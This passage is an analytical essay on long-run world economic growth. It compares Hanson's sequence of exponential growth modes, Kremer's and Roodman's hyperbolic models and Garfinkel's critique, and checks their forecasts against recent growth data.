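Karnofsky accepts that this is conceivable. In a forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*, he called his limit an "intuitive judgment call" and said he would like better estimates. He argues that creatures who understood value well enough to achieve any of this would probably arrange matter in the best way quite quickly and then stop. They would have no reason to spread the improvement over thousands of years at 2 percent a year.

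The reply therefore works only if experiences can improve without limit, or at least if there is no limit to how much people would give up for better ones. Improvements must also continue at a steady percentage rate after people have made use of all available matter. Nobody has good evidence for either condition.

A weaker version of the reply is easier to defend. In Horii's model of ever-new goods, measured GDP grows at a constant rate forever even though no physical quantity grows without limit. A 10^70-fold increase in measured GDP would then be the product of thousands of yearly comparisons, and would not mean that people were 10^70 times better off. Karnofsky explicitly limits his argument to growth in whatever is truly valuable about output, so his claim and Horii's can both be true.

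### Some day or this century

Even if physical limits must eventually end growth, they give almost no reason to expect a slowdown by 2100. A century of growth at 2 percent multiplies output by about seven, which is tiny compared with even the smallest factor in the table.

Population decline matters sooner, but most of its effect also comes after 2100. On the UN's central projection, the world will have 2 billion more people at the end of the century than it had in 2024. If the population instead peaks at 9 billion in 2056 and then shrinks by 1 percent a year, it will be about 5.8 billion in 2100. To keep ideas growing at 1 percent a year through that decline, the research share would have to rise by about 4 percent a year. In the average OECD country, it has recently risen by about 3.5 percent a year. Growth this century therefore depends more on how long countries keep moving people into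 research than on the ceiling.

The UN's projections and lower ones both show population growth ending before 2100. After that, population would no longer support even Jones's growth rate of 0.3 percent a year.

Karnofsky instead uses the atom count to argue that if today's growth can last at most another 82 centuries, it is a brief episode in human history. He says it could end in stagnation, in collapse or in a much faster expansion. The physical limits would be close only if growth became much faster. An economy that doubled every year would grow 10^70-fold in about 230 years, and one that doubled every month would do so in less than 20.

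## Hanson's sequence of exponential growth modes

Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every couple of weeks rests on his finding that growth has already sped up twice, each time by more than a hundredfold. He modelled history as a series of exponential growth modes, long periods in which one process with its own doubling time dominates world output. Historians had long divided the past into hunting, farming and industry, and economists had modelled single transitions between eras, but as far as Hanson knew, nobody had fitted the whole record this way. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, describes his paper as the main attempt to explore whether another mode could follow.

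### Data for two million years

Hanson started from De Long's series for world output, using the version with a fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods. He replaced the three earliest population figures, from Deevey's 1960 article, with two newer ones. John Hawks and colleagues had estimated from genetic evidence that about 10,000 people were alive around two million BC. The second figure was half a million people at some time between one million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered at 750,000 BC.

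The resulting series has 54 points. Only two are earlier than 10,000 BC, although that period makes up more than 99 percent of the time covered. Those two are at least consistent with steady growth. Population doubled about every 220,000 years between them, and about every 250,000 years from the second one to 10,000 BC, when it was 4 million.

For a mode before hunting, Hanson turned to animal brains. Since animals became common about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years. Brain volume relative to body volume to the power 2/3 has doubled every 50 million. Together these give the doublings per million years of the largest brain:

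(2/3)/70 + 1/50 = about 1/34

The largest brain doubled in size every 34 million years, about 16 times in all. Hanson concedes that this growth is not obviously growth in world output.

### A sum of four exponentials

The simpler of his two models adds up exponential terms:

Y = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + c₃ × 2^(t/D₃) + c₄ × 2^(t/D₄)

Here t is the date, each D is a doubling time, and each c sets the size of a term at date zero. Hanson chose the values that minimised the squared differences between the logarithms of the model and the data. Using logarithms makes a 10 percent error count the same in 5000 BC as in 1950. Otherwise, the trillions of dollars produced in recent decades would have determined the fit.

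| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 148 times | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 267 times | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | more than 6.3 |

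The last column compares world output at the end of a mode with what the earlier modes would have produced on their own. Farming, for example, raised output to about 180 (2^7.5) times the level hunting would have reached.

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for a hyperbolic curve. This can't be the error in output itself. De Long's figures fall by 19 percent between 1100 and 1300, while the farming term rises by 17 percent, so the curve must miss at least one of those dates by roughly a fifth. The 1.8 percent is probably an error in the logarithm of output, where the same miss is a much smaller percentage. David Roodman, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, complains that this literature, including Hanson's paper, rarely addresses how to measure the quality of a fit.

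The 58-year term has no obvious historical meaning. Leaving it out made the fit visibly much worse, and Hanson suspects it is needed only because a plain sum switches from farming to industry too abruptly.

### Letting the modes interact

His second model drops the unnamed term and joins the other three with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. If x is the term for the old mode and y the term for the new one, output is

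C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with this weight on the new mode:

w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

Because y grows faster than x, w always rises from near 0 to near 1. The power a determines how quickly. If a is 1, the formula is the plain sum again. If a is very large, growth jumps to the new rate at the moment y overtakes x. If a is close to 0, w hardly moves, and growth stays near the average of the two rates for a very long time. (Hanson describes an a of 0 as adding the two growth rates together, but in the limit the formula averages them.)

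| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the mode before | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of world output | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 | unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The time it takes w to rise from 10 to 90 percent shows what the two powers mean:

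years = ln 81 / (a × difference between the two growth rates)

This gives a transition of about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 years for industry, from roughly 1800 to 2230. Industry's transition is shorter in years but much more gradual relative to the speed of the new mode. It takes 68 of industry's doublings, whereas farming took over within three of its own.

Hanson argues that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting. Farming and industry helped each other because better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology was often useful on farms.

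The 2020 date puzzled Hal Finney, who read a draft that gave it as 2019. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Finney (2000) asked whether world farming could still be larger than industry, and how industry could have produced 9.2 doublings before it had taken over. The formula explains the doublings. In 2000 the industrial term is about a ninth as large as the farming term, but with a power of 0.094 the two combine into more than 500 times what farming would have produced alone, or about nine doublings.

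It also means that the terms cannot literally be sectors of the economy. With De Long's output figure for 1750, the formula puts the industrial term at about one cent in that year. Hanson accepts that much of today's non-farm economy must count as part of the "old" mode. The terms make more sense as growth processes whose influence on the total changes over time.

The CES version and the sum of four exponentials each have eight free parameters, but the CES version's total squared error is 8.5 percent smaller. Hanson prefers the CES version, and its modest improvement in fit has a large effect on his forecast.

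### How fast and how soon

To extrapolate, Hanson assumes that each new mode's speed-up is a random draw from a distribution that stays the same over time. Past speed-ups are then samples of the next one. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, so in the CES version:

| If the next speed-up matches | Divide 329 weeks by | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 152 | 2.1 weeks |
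| Hunting to farming | 246 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 144 | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The same method applied to the sum of four exponentials gives 0.05 years (18 days), 0.1 years, 1 year or 4 years. Most of the precision therefore comes from replacing the awkward 58-year term with a gradual transition.

To estimate when the next transition would come, Hanson first assumed that each mode multiplies world output by a similar amount before the next one takes over. In the CES version, this gives 1976 or 1996, or 2072 if industry went through as many doublings as brain growth did. The first two dates had passed without a transition before he wrote. He then counted only the doublings of a mode's own term after it becomes the largest. Industry's term would become the largest in 2020 and double every 6.3 years. The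 next transition would then come in 2067 if industry matched farming's 7.6 doublings, in 2075 if it matched hunting's 8.9, and in 2120 if it matched the 16 doublings of brain size. His forecast of a transition "within the next century" fits this second rule much better than the first.

Even a gradual transition would be abrupt by ordinary standards. If a were again 0.094 and the new doubling time 2.3 weeks, w would go from 10 to 90 percent in about three years. Hanson described such a transition year by year in an essay that Finney reposted to a mailing list (*Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, 2004). In his example, world growth is 6 percent in 2040 and 8 percent in 2042, which people might just notice. It then reaches 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. The start date is arbitrary, but the pattern of acceleration follows from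 the formula.

Hanson did not expect growth at that pace to last. Even a "slow" new mode, in which the economy doubled every two years for twenty doublings, would be over in forty years. He thought the economy would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

### What the data up to 1900 would have predicted

As a check, Hanson refitted both models using only the data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials forecast that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the CES version forecast 22-fold. De Long's series shows a 37-fold increase. Continuing the 1875 to 1900 growth rate would have given 14-fold, so both models correctly forecast acceleration.

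The CES version was wrong mainly about timing. It put the crossover to industry at about 2060 instead of 2020, but its estimate of the industrial doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the later estimate of 6.3. Hanson concluded that the model's dates are less reliable than its growth rates.

This is weaker evidence than a forecast actually made in 1900, because Hanson chose the form of the models and the number of terms knowing how the twentieth century turned out. The target is also uncertain, since output rose 37-fold with De Long's allowance for new goods but 19-fold without it. The lower figure doesn't make the CES forecast of 22-fold the better one, because the allowance also raises growth in the nineteenth-century data behind both forecasts.

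### A test at the 2020 crossover

Hanson could not check what would happen at the crossover, which was still twenty years away. The comparison that follows is an original calculation from his parameters, not a published test. When the two terms are equal, w is one half whatever the value of a, so world growth should be the average of the two modes' rates. A doubling time of 909 years means growth of about 0.08 percent a year, and one of 6.3 years means 11 percent:

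(0.08 + 11.0) / 2 = about 5.5 percent a year

Actual growth was much slower. It averaged 3.1 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, according to figures in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025). Leaving out 2020 and 2021, the years of the pandemic slump and rebound, raises the average only to 3.5 percent. These figures use purchasing power parity, as De Long's do. At market exchange rates, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) implies an average of 2.7 percent from 2018 to 2025. The IMF forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), which is also far below 5.5 percent.

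The comparison is slightly unfair to Hanson because official statistics leave out De Long's allowance for new goods. That allowance added about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth in the second half of the twentieth century. Adding the same amount to recent growth gives about 3.8 percent, which closes less than a third of the gap.

A longer period gives a similar result. The table uses the IMF's yearly figures for 2001 to 2006, as reproduced in DBnomics' *World* (2022), and the 2025 *Outlook* for later years.

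| World output in 2024, with 2000 as 1 | |
|---|---|
| CES version | 3.6 |
| Sum of four exponentials | 3.0 |
| Actual, with an allowance for new goods | 2.7 |
| Actual, official figures | 2.3 |

The sum of four exponentials came closer both here and in the check on 1900. It also gives the vaguer forecast, with a next doubling time anywhere between 18 days and 4 years.

Given Hanson's warning about dates, a late crossover would be a minor problem. If growth were 3.8 percent and the other parameters were unchanged, the crossover would move to the 2080s, and two of his three dates for the next mode would move from 2067 and 2075 to the 2130s and 2140s. The bigger problem is that growth has not accelerated as the CES version implies. In that version, growth rises from 3.7 percent in 1950 to 5 percent in 2000 and keeps rising. In De Long's adjusted series, growth fell from about 5.5 percent a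 year between 1950 and 1970 to about 4 percent between 1970 and 2000, and it has been no faster since.

Hanson's curves leave out fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, and half a century of slowing could be part of one. World growth also came close to 5.5 percent between 2004 and 2007. But the world economy has so far shown no sign of moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, the figure from which the two-week forecast starts. Finney doubted that figure in 2000, pointing out that even the American stock market had taken 15 to 20 years to double for most of the twentieth century.

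### What could start a new mode

If the economy was always capable of faster growth, something must have held it back. Hanson's simplest explanation is that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology. Farming, for instance, may not have been feasible until hunters lived close enough together. In another version, every economy has some chance of discovering the next mode, and the chance grows with the economy's size. Either way, transitions would come at roughly predictable levels of output. Hanson's plot of growth rates against output looks roughly like a staircase, which fits the idea that each step is a mode that required a large enough economy.

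Scale does not explain what the new process is. On Hanson's account, it should exist in small quantities long before it affects the total, already growing at its own fast rate. He looked for something that was doubling every 6 to 15 years before the industrial transition, and found science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. Farming-era knowledge had spread along with seeds and tools, whereas industry may have depended on networks of specialists who wrote to others in their subject wherever they lived. Hanson says the similar growth rates support this idea "only weakly", and because the doubling times range from 10 to 20 years, a match would have been hard to avoid.

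Hanson's candidate for the next mode is machines that replace human labour. In the 2004 essay he notes that about 70 percent of world income pays for labour, while land and energy take only a small share, so cheap energy or space colonies would change little, but cheap labour could change a lot. So far, machines have mostly helped people do their jobs, which made human labour more valuable, and slow population growth has limited economic growth. Once machines can do almost every task, factories can produce more workers as fast as the economy needs them. Hanson wrote that simple growth models could then easily allow the economy to double in a month, a week or less.

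The same change would push wages down along with the price of machines. Shareholders in the firms that made the machines would become very rich, and Hanson warned that people who lived only on their wages could starve. Anyone who waited to see the transition before preparing might have too little time to find another source of income.

In 2004 Hanson thought ordinary software might need centuries to reach this point. He expected "uploads", detailed computer simulations of scanned human brains, to arrive first, probably within half a century. In his 2023 post *AI Risk Again*, he names AI in general as the most likely cause, perhaps as brain simulations or in "more alien forms". He adds that a fully automated factory can already double in a few months.

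Finney saw a conflict with Hanson's earlier paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), which distinguished a slow mode of growth, limited by people's impatience to consume, from a fast one limited only by the world's wealth. Hanson had concluded that the economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer, so a single invention was unlikely to start the fast mode quickly. Labour's 70 percent share explains why machine workers would matter more than computers did, but not why the economy would absorb them within five years.

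Hanson's own model of an economy with machine intelligence also gave a less extreme result. A reader commenting on his post *Testing My Growth Model* quotes growth of 45 percent a year and a doubling time of 18 months, compared with 4.3 percent and 16 years without such machines. This is a tenfold speed-up, whereas the historical extrapolation assumes at least a 144-fold one.

### Two or three past transitions

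Hanson restated his forecast many times. Hanson (1998) announced the first version by email in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. It already had the sequence of modes but gave a wide range for the next doubling time. In April 2000, Hanson (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, introduced a revision as "a fantastic and radical prediction". In the May version of the paper, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By October, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode, although the abstract now gave that mode's doubling time in days instead of weeks.

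| Date | When the next mode might begin | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Within about 50 years | One month to four years |
| May 2000 | Within a century | About two weeks |
| October 2000 | Within a century | Days, not years |
| 2004 | Within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |
| 2023 | Within the next few centuries | A few months or less |

These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the method. Hanson has only two speed-ups in human output to extrapolate from, or three if the step from animal brains to hunting is counted. If he is right that all speed-ups come from one distribution, and if their logarithms follow a normal curve, the standard 95 percent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from 3 days to 8 weeks with all three cases. With only the two human cases, it runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years, so the next "mode" could be slower than industry.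 Any confidence in a doubling time of weeks therefore depends on treating the evolution of animal brains as part of economic history.

The 2004 essay extends the sequence further. Its lower figure of seven days appears to come from a 300-fold speed-up, and the essay's only speed-up of that size is between the expansion of the universe and the growth of animal brains.

Even the hunting era's growth rate depended on a few data points. Finney's message preserves the tables from a draft of March 2000, before Hanson replaced the oldest population figures. The sum then needed five terms, and the first two doubled every 515,000 years and roughly every 135,000 years. (The table prints the second figure as 13,000, but its other columns show that a digit is missing.) In the CES version, the earliest speed-up was about tenfold. With the newer figures, which Hanson had good reasons to prefer, a single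 hunting mode with a doubling time of about 230,000 years replaced both early terms, while the estimates for farming and industry hardly changed. The claim that every speed-up was of similar size is therefore clearly sensitive to the population estimates before 10,000 BC. AI Impacts finds that these estimates do not seem to affect its own conclusion that large increases in growth are possible.

Hanson has looked to archaeology for more evidence about the early transitions. Many researchers used to believe that modern human behaviour appeared suddenly about 50,000 years ago, which would be a revolution missing from his sequence. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he cites finds that point to slower change: stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. He takes them to support a smooth acceleration from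 about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, much like the acceleration between 1600 and 1900.

This contradicts his paper, which estimated a power of 2.4 for farming, meaning that farming took over within about 2,400 years. A transition as gradual as industry's, with a power of 0.094, would have taken about 60,000 years. The archaeological finds may count against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, but if Hanson reads them correctly, they also count against his estimate for farming. Finds such as old spears also do not show how fast the population was growing.

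*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the more basic objection that we have no rule for when we can extrapolate from past eras. Nobody would use the length of past economic transitions to predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb on New York, because we understand how bombs work and can reason from that. If we understood machine intelligence equally well, we would learn little about it from the history of farming. A commenter who appears to be Hanson replies that critics who call his rates arbitrary "offer no other basis for estimating such rates".

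The reply has some force against people who offer only the possibility of something faster. But Hanson also bases his case on his model of machine labour and on the time an automated factory takes to double, which give doubling times between a few months and 18 months. These estimates depend on assumptions about machines, and engineers can check those assumptions. The estimates would hold even if the similarity between the speed-ups from farming and industry were a coincidence.

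## Separate growth modes or continuous acceleration

Hanson divides history into separate modes of growth. The main rival view is that growth has sped up along a single curve for at least ten thousand years, because a larger economy has more people, who find more ideas and make it grow faster. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that both patterns already appeared in a 1960 graph by Edward Deevey, who plotted a million years of human population on logarithmic axes. The graph shows three waves, for toolmaking, farming and industry, along a nearly straight line that, if extended, reaches infinity around the present.

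If growth comes in separate modes, the growth rate can stay constant for a long time and then jump, whereas under continuous acceleration it should be rising now.

### How population and ideas speed each other up

The continuous reading owes most to Michael Kremer's 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Kremer started from Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until it has used up any gain in income. Suppose that output depends on ideas, people and a fixed amount of land:

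Y = A^σ × L^(1 − θ)

Here θ (theta) is land's share of output. Dividing by L gives income per person:

Y/L = A^σ / L^θ

Better ideas raise income, and crowding lowers it. If income is above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until income has fallen back. Income therefore stays constant over the long run, which requires the top and bottom of the fraction to grow at the same rate. With g as the growth rate of ideas and n as that of population, σg = θn, so

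n = (σ/θ) × g

If σ is 1 and θ is a third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 percent more people, with no increase in income per person.

In the simplest version, everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, and ideas do not get harder to find. The growth rates of ideas and of population are then both proportional to the population. Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, which is hyperbolic growth with a B of 1.

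Growth can also accelerate when ideas do get harder to find. In Jones's research equation, a 1 percent larger stock of ideas cuts the growth rate of ideas by β percent for the same number of researchers. But it also supports σ/θ percent more people, and they raise the growth rate by λσ/θ percent. Growth speeds up if the second effect is larger:

λσ/θ > β

Equivalently, since γ is λσ/β, γ must exceed land's share of output. The table gives the change in the growth rate each time the population doubles, with λ and σ set to 1.

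| β | If land's share is 1/3 | If land's share is 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times as fast | 2.0 times as fast |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 (no change) | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The β of about 3 that Bloom, Jones and colleagues found for the modern American economy would be just enough to stop the acceleration if land's share were a third. It would have little effect if the share were a tenth, the figure Roodman uses for natural resources in his example. Land surely mattered more to ancient farmers than it does today, so Kremer's loop works only if ideas were easier to find in the past than the modern estimate suggests, or if crowding hurt less. Ben Garfinkel likewise found in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when a key parameter comes from more recent data.

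### The population forecast for November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had used the hyperbolic equation in 1960, in the *Science* article that jokingly forecast an infinite population. As Roodman recounts their argument, exponential growth requires no contact between people. Two villages that each grow by 1 percent a year also grow by 1 percent when counted together. But people compete for resources and copy one another's inventions, so the growth rate should depend on the size of the population.

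When B is 1, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. A curve ending on 13 November 2026 would have growth of 1.7 percent a year in 1968, 10 percent in 2016 and 100 percent in 2025. The world's population was growing faster than this in 1968, at 2.1 percent. The date has now passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion and growing by about 0.8 percent a year.

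Kremer extended the population record back to one million BC. According to Roodman, he estimated B at 1.03 in one version and at 1.22 with data that stopped in 1960. But a growth rate can rise with population without leading to infinity. Kremer built on a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which population and technology can make each other grow ever faster and still be finite at every date.

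### Roodman's model of world output

Earlier researchers mostly drew a curve through the historical figures and treated each gap between curve and data as a separate error. But a plague or a lost invention also affects everything that happens afterwards. Roodman therefore used stochastic calculus, the mathematics of continuous random change, which economists use to price stock options. Loosely, his equation for world output is

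growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

where δ (delta) is a constant that allows for decay. He wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in 2026.

For each date, the model gives a probability distribution for output based on the previous figure. Roodman chose the parameters that made the whole sequence most likely. He used data from 10,000 BC onward, with one figure per decade after 1950, and gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. To check the method, he applied it to thousands of simulated histories in which he knew the true B. Its estimates of B had less than half the spread of those from Kremer's method.

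For the real record, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Starting from output in 2019, the median date at which projected output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Including older data, or every year since 1950, gives values of B from 0.43 to 0.63 and median dates from 2041 to 2073. Multiplying or dividing the earliest figures by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, moves the date by only three or four years. Most of the acceleration is recent, so errors in ancient data have little effect on the forecast.

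Roodman also converts his B into Jones's β, a measure of how hard ideas are to find, and gets about 0.8 for the past 12,000 years. The same approach gives 4 for the United States since 1930. If both figures are right, ideas have become harder to find much faster in the past century than before. The long-run figure depends on several simplifying assumptions, so it can't establish this alone.

When Roodman restarted the model in 10,000 BC, one simulated history took off by 3000 BC and others had not done so by AD 5000. With outcomes this varied, the model does not support a projection as precise as the one in Slate Star Codex's *1960*. That popular account of hyperbolic growth suggests that an ancient Egyptian economist could have projected infinite output for around the early twenty-first century.

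Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. One reason is that the equation treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that reach the whole world immediately. Real inventions take time to spread, which would keep output finite, though it could still become extremely large. The model also holds constant the shares of output that people invest, although they would surely change their behaviour if growth reached 30 percent a year.

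The equation also leaves out energy and natural resources. Roodman added them to a simulated economy with several inputs and let production deplete them. Growth still exploded, but resources then collapsed, and output collapsed with them. He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than standard growth models imply and could either surge or crash.

Standard models have steady growth largely because economists build it in. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman imagines an economy that begins with one unit each of labour, physical capital, skills and technology, and reinvests in all of them. Its output rises from 1 to 4 in the first generation and to 36 in the second. By the same rule, it would reach 1,764 in the third. Robert Solow objected to equations in which output would "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". His model avoids this acceleration by letting technology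 and population grow at fixed rates set outside the model.

### Evidence from before the industrial revolution

Everyone in this debate agrees that growth accelerated around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel argues that this acceleration is why hyperbolic curves fit so well, and that the test is whether growth was already accelerating before then. He found very little evidence that it was.

Much of the early data can't settle the question. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700, the range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes 0, which corresponds to constant exponential growth, but excludes Kremer's value of 1 and stops just short of Roodman's population estimate of 0.56.

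A small error in the population estimates could create or remove the early acceleration. In the figures Roodman uses, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 168 million in AD 1 and 438 million in 1500. The average growth rate is higher in the second period, but it would be the same in both if 237 million people had been alive in AD 1. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's post, agreed that an error of this size was plausible. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but did not provide evidence for jumps.

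Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, where more dated remains may indicate more people. Several regions show separate bursts of growth, which he took as weak evidence against a smooth trend. Christiano replied that the bursts come at different times in different places, and that a smooth process with random shocks produces similar bursts. Researchers disagree about how well radiocarbon dates track population, especially when people change how they live and what they leave behind.

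Garfinkel prefers an alternative he calls a "phase transition", a single change from slow to fast growth over a few centuries. Most prominent economic historians give an account of this kind. In Robert Allen's version, expanding trade raised English wages while coal was cheap, which made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour by burning fuel. Those inventions made further invention profitable, and the process spread abroad. Earlier economies had depended on plants for food, fuel and animal power, which limited how much energy each person could use.

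This account explains where the industrial revolution happened better than Kremer's does. China had about 30 times Britain's population and was similarly advanced, but it produced few of the new technologies. Kremer's model predicts how fast ideas arrive in a population that shares them, so it gives little indication of which part of Eurasia would industrialise first. Garfinkel finds it implausible that differences in institutions, culture and energy were secondary to population. Roodman replies that economists usually count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that more people can try out more ways of organising a society.

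Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Growth accelerates whenever B is above 0, even if the growth rate doesn't double each time the economy doubles.

The economic historian Anton Howes suggested how jumps could add up to a smooth curve. Each new technology gives a large boost to its first users and less to later ones, until everyone who can use it has it. Growth looks continuous when these boosts come close together, but if they come far apart, the economy seems to stagnate between them. A big improvement in one industry can also have little effect on world output if that industry is a small part of the economy, as manufacturing was in 1300.

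### How well each reading fits

Roodman's model has four parameters, and each of Hanson's has eight. Extra parameters nearly always improve a fit, so Hanson's curves need to fit considerably better to justify the additional four. Nobody can say exactly how much better, because Hanson did not specify how random errors arise. Roodman decisively rejected a single exponential growth rate for all 12,000 years, but neither Hanson nor Garfinkel proposes one.

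The industrial revolution is the strongest evidence against perfectly smooth acceleration. Roodman simulated output in 1820 using only the data up to 1700, and actual output was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. When he repeated this for 1870 and 1913, using all the data before each date, actual output was again above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier trend. The figures since 1990 are all unusually low compared with the simulations.

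The next table compares actual growth with the growth implied by Roodman's and Hanson's published parameters. Roodman's column starts each decade from actual output, and Hanson's uses his preferred version of his model. The calculations are new, and neither of them published them.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Roodman's model | Hanson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1960 | 4.7 percent | 1.6 percent | 3.9 percent |
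| 1960 to 1970 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 1970 to 1980 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 1980 to 1990 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 1990 to 2000 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 2000 to 2010 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2010 to 2019 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

Hanson's and Roodman's models both predict that growth rises in every decade, but actual growth fell after the 1960s and never returned to its earlier rate. After a 0.7-percentage-point adjustment for the new goods in Hanson's data, his model is off by about 1 percentage point on average and Roodman's by about 2. For 2019 to 2026, Roodman's parameters imply growth of about 8 percent a year, but actual growth has been around 3 percent.

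Roodman's equation also allows large random shocks, so one slow decade does not refute it. In the model, a typical shock by 2019 would change annual growth by about 10 percentage points. But in his data, growth stayed between about −1 and 7 percent in every year from 1951 to 2019, which is both slower and far steadier than the model implies. Roodman chose the size of the shocks partly to keep the mathematics manageable, and he acknowledges that this may misstate how random history is.

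### The demographic transition

Kremer's loop requires people to turn higher output into more children, and in rich countries they stopped doing so. In a report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson dates the change to around 1880, when birth rates began to fall even though incomes were rising. Demographers call this shift to smaller families the demographic transition. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s.

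The economist Oded Galor offers one explanation, which Roodman builds into his own model. He argues that as technology improved, education became more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Richer societies then had better-educated people instead of larger populations.

This change connects semi-endogenous theory to the long record. Jones's equation for new ideas can apply in both periods, and only the equation for population has to change:

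| | What determines population growth | What happens to the growth of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | Better technology feeds more people, so n = (σ/θ) × g | It accelerates if λσ/θ is above β |
| After the transition | Families choose to have fewer children as they get richer | It moves towards λn/β |

Once population growth stops responding to output, new ideas no longer lead to the extra researchers needed to offset the rising difficulty of finding more ideas. Growth then moves toward the semi-endogenous rate, although in Jones's account rising research intensity and schooling have so far kept it above that rate.

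Several economists have put both periods into a single model. Jones's 2001 model covers population and income since 25,000 BC, and its birth rates depend on the economy. His value for β corresponds to about 0.5, again well below the modern estimate of 3. Davidson considers semi-endogenous theory about 75 percent likely to explain the recent period of steady growth.

Davidson found it less likely that growth stopped accelerating because ideas suddenly became much harder to find. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating in the twentieth century, despite the measured difficulty of research, if higher output had still led to a larger population. Without that population response, acceleration would have ended even if research had stayed much easier. The finding that growth would have kept accelerating depends on land and other fixed resources being a small part of the economy,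 which is reasonable for the twentieth century. At a land share of a third, a β of 3 would have been enough to end the acceleration.

The break in the loop explains why growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating better than it explains when world growth peaked. Birth rates fell in rich countries from about 1880, but world population growth kept rising until 1968, and world output grew fastest in the 1950s and 1960s. Poorer countries went through the demographic transition later, and countries such as Japan were catching up by adopting existing technology.

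### The slowdown since the 1960s

Slower population growth directly accounts for more than half of the slowdown in world output growth. In Roodman's data, output growth fell from 5.0 percent a year in the 1960s to 3.6 percent in the 2010s, while population growth fell from 1.95 to 1.15 percent. Growth in income per person fell from 3.0 percent in the 1960s to 1.3 percent in the 1980s, then recovered to 2.4 percent by the 2010s.

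Christiano argues that we should measure the wait for another acceleration in doublings of output rather than years, since hyperbolic growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. World output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BC and 1500, and about three times between 1960 and 2019. On his measure, the slow decades since 1960 are a substantial part of the record, though they cover only sixty of its 12,000 years. The data for those decades are also much better. In 2020 Christiano still thought that acceleration would probably resume eventually, but he accepted that decades of slow growth made stagnation more likely.

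The forecasts from Roodman's model have moved accordingly. With data only up to 2000, its median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data delayed that date by 16 years, to 2047. When Roodman used De Long's series up to 2000 instead, the median date was 2022.

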